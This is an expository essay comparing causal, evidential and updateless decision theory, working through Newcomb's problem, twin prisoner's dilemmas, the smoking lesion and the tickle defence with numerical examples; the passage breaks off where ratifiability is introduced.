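# When Causal, Evidential and Updateless Decision Theory Agree, and Where They Diverge

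## The three theories and the kinds of agreement between them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses an act with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) all keep this rule. They differ in which probabilities they use, and in whether the agent should evaluate each act when she faces the choice or a whole plan made in advance. Often these differences don't affect what she does. Working out whether they do in a particular problem is harder than the famous examples suggest, partly because "the theories agree" can mean several things, some of them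 much weaker than they sound.

### The formulas

A student might decide not to study for an exam because, whether she passes or fails, she would be better off without a dull week of work. This reasoning mistakenly treats passing as independent of whether she studies. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns utilities of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to not studying and passing, and −2 to not studying and failing. If she is 90% confident of passing when she studies but only 20% confident when she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she does better to study.

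Evidentialists and causalists both diagnose the mistake that way, but they mean different things by "independent". Evidentialists mean probabilistic independence, where learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of the state. Causalists mean that the act does not influence the state, even if it is evidence of it. Studying is evidence of a pass only because it helps to cause one, so both camps give the student the same advice.

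EDT's formula lets the probability of each state vary with the act:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s conditional on the agent's doing a, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. The letter V goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who called this quantity an act's value and took it to measure how good it would be to learn that one had performed the act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). If the agent is certain that she will not do a, P(s | a) is undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, leave such acts out of the comparison.

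David Lewis's version of CDT, from 1981, uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she now does. She may not know which K is true, and nothing she does now can make one of them true, so she averages over them with their unconditional probabilities. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the result as

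U(a) = Σ_K P(K) u(a, K)

If the result still depends partly on chance once K is fixed, u(a, K) is itself an average over the possible results. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use Judea Pearl's causal graphs and write U(a) as the expectation of utility given do(a). Here do(a) sets the act to a, recomputes every variable downstream of the act and leaves the other variables unchanged, so the act no longer carries information about its own causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal formulations give equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions. The choice between K and do(a) is mostly a matter of convenience.

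An evidentialist can use Lewis's hypotheses too. V is the same however one divides up the possibilities, by an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's from which the textbook chapter derives EDT's formula. Therefore V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) u(a, K), which differs from CDT's U(a) only in having P(K | a) in place of P(K).

UDT changes the thing that the agent evaluates. A policy π assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation that she might make. She ranks policies by her prior, the probabilities she had before observing anything:

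EU(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) u(h)

where h runs over the complete histories that the problem allows. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where the theory grew up, describes the optimal agent in these terms, as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions by its prior beliefs. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up the act that the best policy assigns to it. She does not recalculate.

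### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of conflict between CDT and EDT is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

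| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. For an EDT agent,

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box. (One passage of their paper prints $999,000 for the first figure; a later passage has the correct one.)

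A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the box no longer depend on anything she does, so she considers two dependency hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty. If p is her probability that the box is full, then U(one box) = p × $1,000,000, while U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she doesn't need to estimate p.

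For UDT there is only one observation to plan for, so a policy is a probability q of one-boxing. The expected payoff of adopting it is q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × $11,000, which is highest at q = 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also give one-boxing as the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility before the agent observes anything. They note that a causalist could also rank policies from some earlier moment by what adopting them would cause, but her ranking would depend on which moment she picked and on how the predictor works. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, no policy she adopts later affects the forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every point after her birth. Cooper and colleagues therefore define the optimum evidentially, conditional on adopting the policy,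 and "ex ante optimal" has that sense from here on.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the general condition for EDT to recommend one-boxing. The probability of a two-boxing forecast given that the agent two-boxes must exceed its probability given that she one-boxes by more than the ratio of the sure sum to the prize, which is 0.001 here. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, that accuracy must be above 50.05%, the threshold in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

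| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | U(both boxes) − U(one box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have argued about the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, and it seems perverse to reject advice one can already predict. One can tell whether the theories agree about a problem without settling which of them is right about this one.

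### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

UDT began as a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published on 13 August 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. The name came later. Dai imagines a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, a string holding all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S, and S may be unsure which program that is. Returning Y on input X makes a difference wherever a program calls S with X or runs something logically equivalent to S, such as a perfect predictor's model of S. S returns the output with the best expected consequences across all the programs it cares about, and never updates its probabilities on X.

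Updateless decision theory can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The algorithm has to state the probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. It does best by reporting the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After two red draws this is 3/8, the same answer a Bayesian would reach by updating.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out. On input X, return the Y that maximises

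EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

where E is a joint execution history of all the programs, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would come about if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and offered it as a placeholder, since nobody knew how an algorithm should handle uncertainty about mathematics and logic.

This is UDT 1.0, which chooses one output for the input it receives. In February 2010 Dai published a case in which this can fail. Someone copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each picks A or B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry both options are worthless. If it implies that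 copy 2 picks B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing. UDT 1.1 instead evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings assign the copies different options. Both copies run the same calculation and settle on the same mapping, and each picks the option it assigns to their number. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping f that maximises Σ_E M(f, E) U(E) and then returns f(X) for its input X.

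A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that the problem persists even without a tie between two equally good mappings. If the game is changed so that both copies prefer one of the two mismatched outcomes, the tie disappears, but copy 1 still has no proof that its own choice implies any particular payoff. A defender of UDT 1.0 can stipulate a mathematical intuition that already contains the right answer, but then the copies coordinate because of that stipulation. From here on, "UDT" means the version that chooses policies.

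Few theorems mention M, because nobody has specified it closely enough to prove much about it. Theorems generally use the ex ante optimal policy instead. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines this policy on a game tree with one player and known probabilities for chance moves. A strategy sets the probability of each act at each information set, which is a group of decision points the player cannot tell apart. The value of a strategy is the sum, over the endpoints of the tree, of each endpoint's utility times the probability of reaching it, and an ex ante optimal strategy maximises that value. Cooper and colleagues extend the definition to predictors and psychological twins by adding a dependence function, which maps the agent's policy to the policy of each thing that depends on it. For the 99% predictor, an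 agent who one-boxes with probability q faces a full box with probability 0.01 + 0.98q.

The substitution leaves out any uncertainty the agent has about the dependence function, because it treats that function as part of the problem description. An agent who knows her own source code may still not know what it will return, let alone what a predictor running some other program would have forecast if her code returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same difficulty in functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which the agent evaluates the possible outputs of her decision procedure. They assume a graph of the logical dependencies is given, and say that deriving one from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. So a theorem about the ex ante optimal policy applies to a UDT agent only if her mathematical intuition would give her the dependence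 function that the theorem assumes.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that two decision theories agree may mean only that they recommend the same act in one problem. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a 50.04% accurate predictor, V(both boxes) is $500,600 and V(one box) is $500,400, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, just as a CDT agent does. But the EDT agent's margin is $200, compared with $1,000 for the CDT agent, and a small change in the payoffs can end the agreement. If the transparent box holds $500 instead of $1,000, V(both boxes) drops to $500,100, and the EDT agent switches to one box while the CDT agent still takes both.

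The claim that V(a) = U(a) for every act is much stronger. If the values match because P(K | a) = P(K) for every act a and every dependency hypothesis K, no change to the payoffs can make them differ. Yudkowsky and Soares state a result of this kind. When the act causes every correlation between it and variables other than the agent's decision function, conditioning on the act, intervening on it, and the calculation in their own theory all give the same expected utility. Even then, two agents can behave differently if acts tie for best and the agents break the tie differently.

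Other theorems are about sets of policies. In some versions of CDT and EDT, an agent may choose only a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best once she is certain of choosing it. Several policies can be ratifiable, so a proof that the same ones are ratifiable under both theories doesn't show which one each agent will choose. Tewolde and colleagues report a match of this type between two notions of a stable strategy for forgetful players, one from CDT and one from EDT, each with its own rule for self-locating beliefs (beliefs about what moment it is or which copy one is). The same strategies are stable under both notions in any game where the player never reaches the same information set twice in a single run.

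In a weaker kind of agreement, the set of policies one theory permits contains the set another permits. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, every ex ante optimal strategy is stable in both senses, and Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT permits include the ex ante optimal ones. But a permitted policy may not be ex ante optimal. Suppose an agent picks left or right on Monday, forgets what she picked, and picks again on Tuesday, knowing which day it is. Two lefts pay 10, two rights pay 4, and one of each pays nothing. Picking left on both days is ex ante optimal. Planning to pick right on both days is also stable, because switching to left on one day, with the other day's pick held fixed, would reduce her payoff from 4 to 0. The containment theorem holds in this game, but it shows only that her theory permits the best policy, so she may still follow the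 worse plan and get 4.

### Giving every theory the same problem

These claims are meaningful only if the agents face the same problem. CDT needs a causal structure as well as probabilities, and it is easy to write the causal model for one agent and the probabilities for the other without noticing that the two are inconsistent.

Suppose a pill has no effect on health, taking it reduces utility by 1, and being healthy adds 10. An analyst applying CDT draws a graph with no connection between pill and health and a 60% chance of health, which gives U(take) = 5 and U(skip) = 6. An analyst applying EDT uses a survey in which 80% of the people who take the pill are healthy and 40% of the others are, which gives V(take) = 7 and V(skip) = 4. The answers differ because the survey contradicts the graph, not because the theories conflict. A graph with no connection of any kind implies that both groups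 are equally likely to be healthy, so an EDT agent who believed it would also skip the pill.

The remedy is to derive both calculations from one model. Suppose that half of the population is rich, that 90% of the rich and 30% of the poor are healthy, and that five-sixths of the people who take the pill are rich but only one-sixth of those who don't. This model reproduces the survey even though the pill has no effect on health. An agent who doesn't know whether she is rich values taking the pill at 7 and skipping it at 4 if she conditions, but at 5 and 6 if she intervenes, so the two theories really do disagree. An agent who knows that she is rich gets 8 for taking the pill and 9 for skipping it by either method, so she skips it under both theories.

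In Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Newcomb's problem, the EDT and CDT agents share one table of probabilities, and the CDT agent also has a causal graph. The table leaves unspecified the agent's prior probability that she will one-box. The CDT agent's choice does not depend on this value, but the EDT agent's does at the extremes. If she is already certain that she will two-box, she has no probabilities conditional on one-boxing, and she two-boxes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses a single set of structural equations for both theories, in which the forecast stays the same whichever act the agent performs.

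For UDT, the shared model must also include the observations the agent might make and how other things depend on her policy. A model can contain enough information for one theory but not for another. Cooper and colleagues' framework has a dependence function but no record of what the agent sees at each decision point, so, as they point out, it does not always determine what an ordinary CDT agent would do.

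The choice of model is not neutral, even when the theories share one. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a graph in which a node for the output of the agent's decision function is upstream of both her act and the forecast. If she intervenes on that node with the same do operation, she one-boxes. This could be called a kind of CDT, but in this report "CDT" refers only to interventions on the act itself.

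Once one model is fixed, it makes sense to start by comparing P(K | a) with P(K), since this check requires the least of the model. The comparison shows whether the act is evidence about anything it does not cause. If it is, the agent's knowledge of her own motives or decision may already include that evidence, so self-knowledge is the second check. These two checks concern EDT and CDT. The third check, which brings in UDT, is whether an observation can change which plan looks best. Forgetting and copying come next, because in those problems the agent needs a rule for self-locating beliefs before the formulas yield any number. Predictors who only resemble the agent come last, since the results about them build on the results about exact copies.

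## Checking whether an action is evidence about things it does not cause

An act can be evidence about things it does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second. EDT and CDT can assign an act different values only if the act is evidence about something it does not affect and that thing matters to the agent.

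### The gap between V and U

EDT weights each dependency hypothesis by P(K | a) where CDT uses P(K), so subtracting U(a) from V(a) gives

V(a) − U(a) = Σ_K [P(K | a) − P(K)] u(a, K)

If P(K | a) = P(K) for every K and every available act, each bracket is zero and the two theories value every act alike, whatever the payoffs. This is Lewis's independence condition, and no weaker condition guarantees agreement for all payoffs. If an act changes the probability of even one K, V and U differ for an agent who cares only about whether that K is true. V and U can still be equal for some payoffs. The brackets for an act always add up to zero, so if the act only shifts probability among hypotheses with the same payoff, the terms cancel.

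In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.5. The gap is (0.99 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 = $490,000 for one-boxing and −$490,000 for two-boxing. If she is instead 99% sure that she will take both boxes, the probability that the box is full drops to 0.0198, and the gaps become $970,200 and −$9,800. An act that she fully expects to perform tells her almost nothing new, so its own gap is small even when the theories disagree sharply. What determines the choice is the difference between the gaps, which is $980,000 in both versions:

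V(a) − V(b) = [U(a) − U(b)] + [gap(a) − gap(b)]

Here U(one box) − U(both boxes) is −$1,000, so V favours one-boxing by $979,000.

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses conditionals in place of dependency hypotheses. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* states this version as weighting each outcome O by the probability that O would result if the agent did a, written P(a □→ O). EDT instead weights O by P(O | a). Whenever the agent does a, the conditional "if I did a, O would result" is true exactly when O is, so P(O | a) equals P(a □→ O | a). The two weights therefore match if doing a is no evidence about what doing a would lead to, which is the same independence condition in different notation.

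In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow proves that Lewis's U and Gibbard and Harper's are equal if there is always a definite fact about which outcome each act would produce and each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. The first assumption can fail when an act's outcome depends on chance. Suppose someone offers a $1 bet on a coin toss at a price of $100, so that the buyer loses $99 or $100. If neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true before the toss, both conditionals have probability zero, so the bet has a utility of zero on Gibbard and Harper's theory, which permits her to buy it. Lewis's hypotheses avoid this problem because they specify the chances that each act would produce, so they are safer to use for the check when a problem involves real chance.

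### Reading the condition off a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so an act influences only what can be reached by following arrows forward from it. A back-door path is any route between act and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the act, such as act ← cause → outcome. The act can be evidence about the outcome through such a path, even though it does not influence the outcome through it. The agent can close the path by observing the cause in the middle. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is already closed, and observing that variable or anything downstream of it opens the path.

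Pearl showed that P(outcome | a) = P(outcome | do(a)) when no back-door path between act and outcome is open. Intervening differs from conditioning only in cutting the arrows into the act, and cutting them makes no difference if they carried no information about the outcome.

An agent who has observed every direct cause of her act (its "parents" in the graph) always meets this condition. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. Let z be the observed values of the act's parents. The operation do(a) deletes the factor P(a | z) from the product and keeps the rest. Conditioning on a and z divides the whole product by P(a | z) P(z), so the same factor cancels:

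P(x | a, z) = [P(a | z) × other factors] / [P(a | z) P(z)] = P(x | do(a), z)

Here x is any setting of the remaining variables. Hidden causes further back don't matter, since they affect the act only through its parents. The agent often doesn't need to observe all of the parents. In the pill example, it was enough for her to know her wealth, because wealth was the only thing that linked taking the pill to health.

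Everyday choices frequently pass the check for this reason. Suppose a woman reads the weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella, with these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 7 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

It rains on 70% of days with a rain forecast and on 10% of other days. Half of all forecasts are for rain. She takes the umbrella on 90% of days with a rain forecast and on 10% of other days, and the exceptions come from absent-mindedness unrelated to the weather. Today's forecast is for rain. Once she has read it, her act is no further evidence about the weather, so V(take) = U(take) = 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 and V(leave) = U(leave) = 3. She should take the umbrella according to both theories.

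EDT's probabilities are conditional on everything the agent knows, including the forecast, so EDT doesn't use the raw frequencies from a diary of her past behaviour. It rained on 64% of the days when she took the umbrella and on only 16% of the days when she left it. Putting those frequencies into EDT's formula would give 7.36 for taking it and 8.4 for leaving it, which would favour leaving it as if that could prevent rain.

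### How much evidence it takes to change the choice

Independence guarantees that EDT and CDT agents make the same choice, but they can also do so without it, when the evidence favours the act that CDT recommends anyway. In a perverse version of Newcomb's problem, the 99% accurate predictor fills the opaque box only if it forecast two-boxing. V(both boxes) is then $991,000 and V(one box) is $10,000. EDT and CDT agents both two-box, even though the act is strong evidence about something it does not cause.

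In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the evidence favors one-boxing while CDT recommends two-boxing, so the theories disagree only if the evidence is strong enough. The 50.05% threshold applies when the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. More generally, let c₁ be the agent's probability that the prediction is correct given that she one-boxes, and c₂ her probability that it is correct given that she two-boxes. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) states that the theories disagree if and only if the average of c₁ and c₂ is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to the agent as the thousand, r is 0.01 and the threshold is 50.5%.

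An EDT agent's choice depends on the average of the conditional probabilities c₁ and c₂, which cannot be worked out from the overall share of forecasts that are right. Suppose 95% of people take both boxes and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1, so the average is 0.5 and an EDT agent who adopts these frequencies as her own probabilities takes both boxes. Suppose another predictor, with the same population, forecasts one-boxing for everyone except 0.2% of the two-boxers. It is right only about 5% of the time, but c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0.002, so the average is 0.501 and the EDT agent takes one box, which she values at $1,000,000 against $999,000 for both.

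Lewis used the low threshold to argue that conflicts between the theories are common. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. Neither can affect the other's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a forecast of the agent's choice instead. Lewis argues that it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes before the choice, or whether anyone makes one at all, provided the million depends on some process that the agent cannot influence and that tends to match her choice. Putting a replica of her in the same situation would be such a process. Another person who thinks somewhat as she does is a poor replica, but may still match her choice often enough to exceed the 50.05% threshold. So each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner is the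 predictor.

Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that the two are not one problem because Lewis overlooked epistemic asymmetries between them. The check doesn't depend on settling this, since it uses only the agent's probabilities and payoffs. If people have weaker grounds for relying on a fellow prisoner's similarity to them than on a predictor's record, they will assign a lower probability to the prisoner's choice matching their own.

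The required similarity depends heavily on the payoffs. Consider a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who know that they think alike, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Then U(cooperate) = 3q and U(defect) = 3q + 2, so CDT recommends defecting, which scores 2 higher whatever q is. Let m be the probability that the twins match, whichever act the player chooses. Then V(cooperate) = 3m and V(defect) = 2m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 3m, so EDT recommends cooperating only if m > 5/6.

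| Probability of matching | V(cooperate) | V(defect) | U(defect) − U(cooperate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With an 80% match, both theories recommend defecting here. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example with the same 80% match where they disagree. Each prisoner serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves 8 years. Staying silent then has an evidential value of −2.4, and confessing has −4.

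A general formula covers all of these games. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. EDT recommends cooperating when

m > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

The textbook's sentences give 8/12, or two-thirds. Lewis's money gives 1,001/2,000, which is 50.05% again.

In a large group, the same effect can arise even if any two people resemble each other less. In an exercise from the same chapter, a voter assigns a utility of 100 to her candidate's victory and −1 to the act of voting, and thinks her vote has a 0.001 chance of deciding the election. The expected utility of voting is then 0.001 × 100 − 1 = −0.9, so a CDT agent stays at home. If she also estimates that about 1% of the candidate's supporters are reasoning as she is and will reach the same conclusion, the causal calculation doesn't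 change. But an EDT agent should vote if the probability of victory given that she votes is more than one percentage point higher than if she doesn't. Her own vote raises the probability by 0.1 points, so the evidence about like-minded supporters would have to raise it by more than 0.9 points.

### Errors in applying the check

The formula is reliable only if the causal graph is correct, and the most natural mistake is to leave out a common cause. The graph for twin prisoners needs a node for their shared way of thinking, with arrows to both choices, which opens a back-door path between the choices. An analyst might omit this node because the prisoners sit in separate cells, and conclude that EDT and CDT must both recommend defection. That may be right for strangers, but it doesn't follow for twins. In the smoking lesion problem, the gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer has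 the same position in the graph.

Common causes can also be harder to spot than a twin or a gene. Kment discusses Arif Ahmed's bet, in which the agent is certain of determinism. Let H be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, makes it inevitable that she won't raise her arm. Raising her arm pays $10 if H is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT, as Gibbard and Harper formulate it, recommends raising her arm, which is $9 better whether or not H is true. But given determinism, H is false if she raises her arm and true if she keeps it down, so V(raise) = −$1 and V(keep down) = $1. Kment and Ahmed both think she should keep it down. Someone who searched only for predictors and lookalikes would find neither here and wrongly report that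 the theories agree.

Other errors make an action look like evidence when it isn't. Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 adults run, and that a fifth of the runners and a fifth of the non-runners have weak hearts, so running is no evidence about anyone's heart. The local hospital admits everyone with a weak heart, a quarter of the runners with sound hearts (mostly for knee problems) and a twentieth of the non-runners with sound hearts. Among its patients, 50% of the runners and 83% of the non-runners have weak hearts. Running and heart trouble both lead to hospital admission, so looking only at patients creates a correlation between them. A healthy resident who took her conditional probabilities from the hospital's records would treat running as good news about her heart and find a gap between V and U that doesn't exist in her situation.

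Sometimes the agent really has observed a common effect, and her action is then evidence about something it does not cause. In XOR blackmail, for example, she has read a letter whose arrival depended partly on a forecast of her response. So more information can open a back-door path as well as close one, unless it includes all the causes of her act.

A bad choice of states can produce either kind of mistake. If the student deciding whether to study is equally likely to do either, her overall chance of passing is 55%. An analyst who treats "pass" and "fail" as the dependency hypotheses would then calculate causal values of −3.05 for studying and 1.85 for not studying, and wrongly conclude that CDT disagrees with EDT about studying for exams. But passing depends on studying, so neither state is a dependency hypothesis. A proper list might be that she would pass either way (20%), pass only if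 she studied (70%), or fail either way (10%). With these weights, U(study) = 0.1 and U(don't study) = −0.6, the same values that EDT gives.

Before comparing P(K | a) with P(K), one has to confirm that each state K would stay the same whichever act the agent performed. Otherwise one can miss a real conflict between V and U, as in Newcomb's problem. Kment stipulates that the agent is 99% confident that the forecast is correct, both unconditionally and given either choice, so the states "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" are probabilistically independent of her act. But whether the forecast is right still depends on what she does, because the forecast is already fixed and changing her choice would change whether it matches. An analyst who checked only for probabilistic independence would conclude that V and U are equal, and would wrongly present $990,000 for one box and $11,000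 for both as the values CDT assigns.

Finally, if the agent is certain that she won't do a, V(a) is undefined, and so is the gap. U(a) is usually still defined, because its weights P(K) do not depend on the act. But Lewis defines u(a, K) as an average conditional on a and K, so it is also undefined in this case unless the act and the hypothesis together determine the payoff, as they do in Newcomb's table.

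The same difficulty limits the result about observing all of an act's causes. That derivation cancelled P(a | z), which requires P(a | z) to be above zero. If the observed causes determine what the agent will do, V and U agree about that act, but V is undefined for any alternative. Decision theorists have proposed repairs, which matter most for the betting arguments discussed later. Giving the alternative a tiny probability makes V defined, but its value then depends entirely on how the agent would come to take that alternative. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take both boxes and would take just one only if her hand slipped. If the predictor cannot foresee slips, the opaque box is as likely to be full when she takes one box as when she takes both, so EDT recommends taking both.

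## Checking whether self-knowledge removes the remaining correlation

The first check may show that an act is evidence about something the agent cares about but doesn't affect. But EDT uses the probabilities she has when she chooses, and by then she may know a good deal about herself. If she already knows whatever she could learn about herself from her act, the act gives her no further evidence and V equals U.

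### The tickle defence

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed the tickle or its absence, her choice gives her no more information about the box, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Agents don't usually get such a signal, but in the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, known as a metatickle, always plays the same role.

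Eells's argument, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, presents it, rests on a premise about how common causes affect rational people. The cause leads a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state that matters to the agent, and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. According to the premise, the cause makes no further difference to the act once T is given:

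P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no evidence about the cause either:

P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A)

If the act is evidence about S only because it is evidence about C, then P(S | T, A) = P(S | T). An agent who knows T calculates V from the left side and U from the right side, so V = U. In a causal graph, T lies in the middle of the back-door path from act to state, and knowing T closes the path.

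A numerical version of the smoking lesion problem shows the effect. A gene causes both cancer and a craving to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Of 1,000 people, 500 have the gene. The craving affects 400 of those with the gene and 100 of those without it. Regardless of their genes, 90% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Cancer develops in 50% of people with the gene and 10% of those without it. For everyone, smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100.

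An agent who doesn't know whether she has the craving can work out that 370 of the 500 smokers have the gene but only 130 of the 500 non-smokers do. Her risk of cancer is therefore 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 10% = 39.6% if she smokes and 20.4% if she doesn't.

| What she knows | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains | V(smoke) | V(abstain) | U(smoke) | U(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her craving | 39.6% | 20.4% | −29.6 | −20.4 | −20 | −30 |
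| She has the craving | 42% | 42% | −32 | −42 | −32 | −42 |
| She doesn't have it | 18% | 18% | −8 | −18 | −8 | −18 |

Before she knows whether she has the craving, EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Once she knows, both recommend smoking, whether or not she has it. Discovering the craving raises her estimate of her cancer risk from 30% to 42%, but abstaining would not lower that estimate.

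The argument fails if the gene also affects smoking by a route other than the craving. Suppose 90% of people with the craving still smoke, but the rate is 95% among those with the gene and 70% among those without it, perhaps because the gene also weakens self-control. Of 500 people with the craving, 380 of the 450 smokers then have the gene, compared with 20 of the 50 abstainers. A woman who knows she has the craving now puts her risk at 43.8% if she smokes and 26% if she abstains, so V(smoke) = −33.8 and V(abstain) = −26. EDT again recommends abstaining, even though she knows her desire perfectly well. One therefore has to trace every route from the cause to the act and confirm that the agent knows something that blocks each of them, rather than just find a feeling that correlates with the cause. If the remaining correlation is weak, EDT still recommends smoking here, as long as smoking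 raises her estimated risk by less than ten percentage points.

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor detected something that influences the agent's choice only through beliefs and desires she knows about, she assigns the same probability p to the opaque box being full whichever act she considers. Then V(both boxes) exceeds V(one box) by $1,000, just as U(both boxes) exceeds U(one box) by $1,000. Khan notes that this also assumes the common cause doesn't affect the agent's choice by changing her decision rule. That is plausible for a gene that causes a craving, but less plausible in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor could well base a forecast on which decision theory people follow. The agent's self-knowledge therefore has to include her decision rule too.

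### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Richard Jeffrey tried to get the same result without assuming anything about common causes. He advised agents to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes this precise by distinguishing the decision to do a, written a*, from doing a. An act a is ratifiable if V(a | a*) is at least as high as V(b | a*) for every alternative b. The agent can consider doing b after deciding on a because she might fail to carry out her decision, for instance if she has a stroke on the way.

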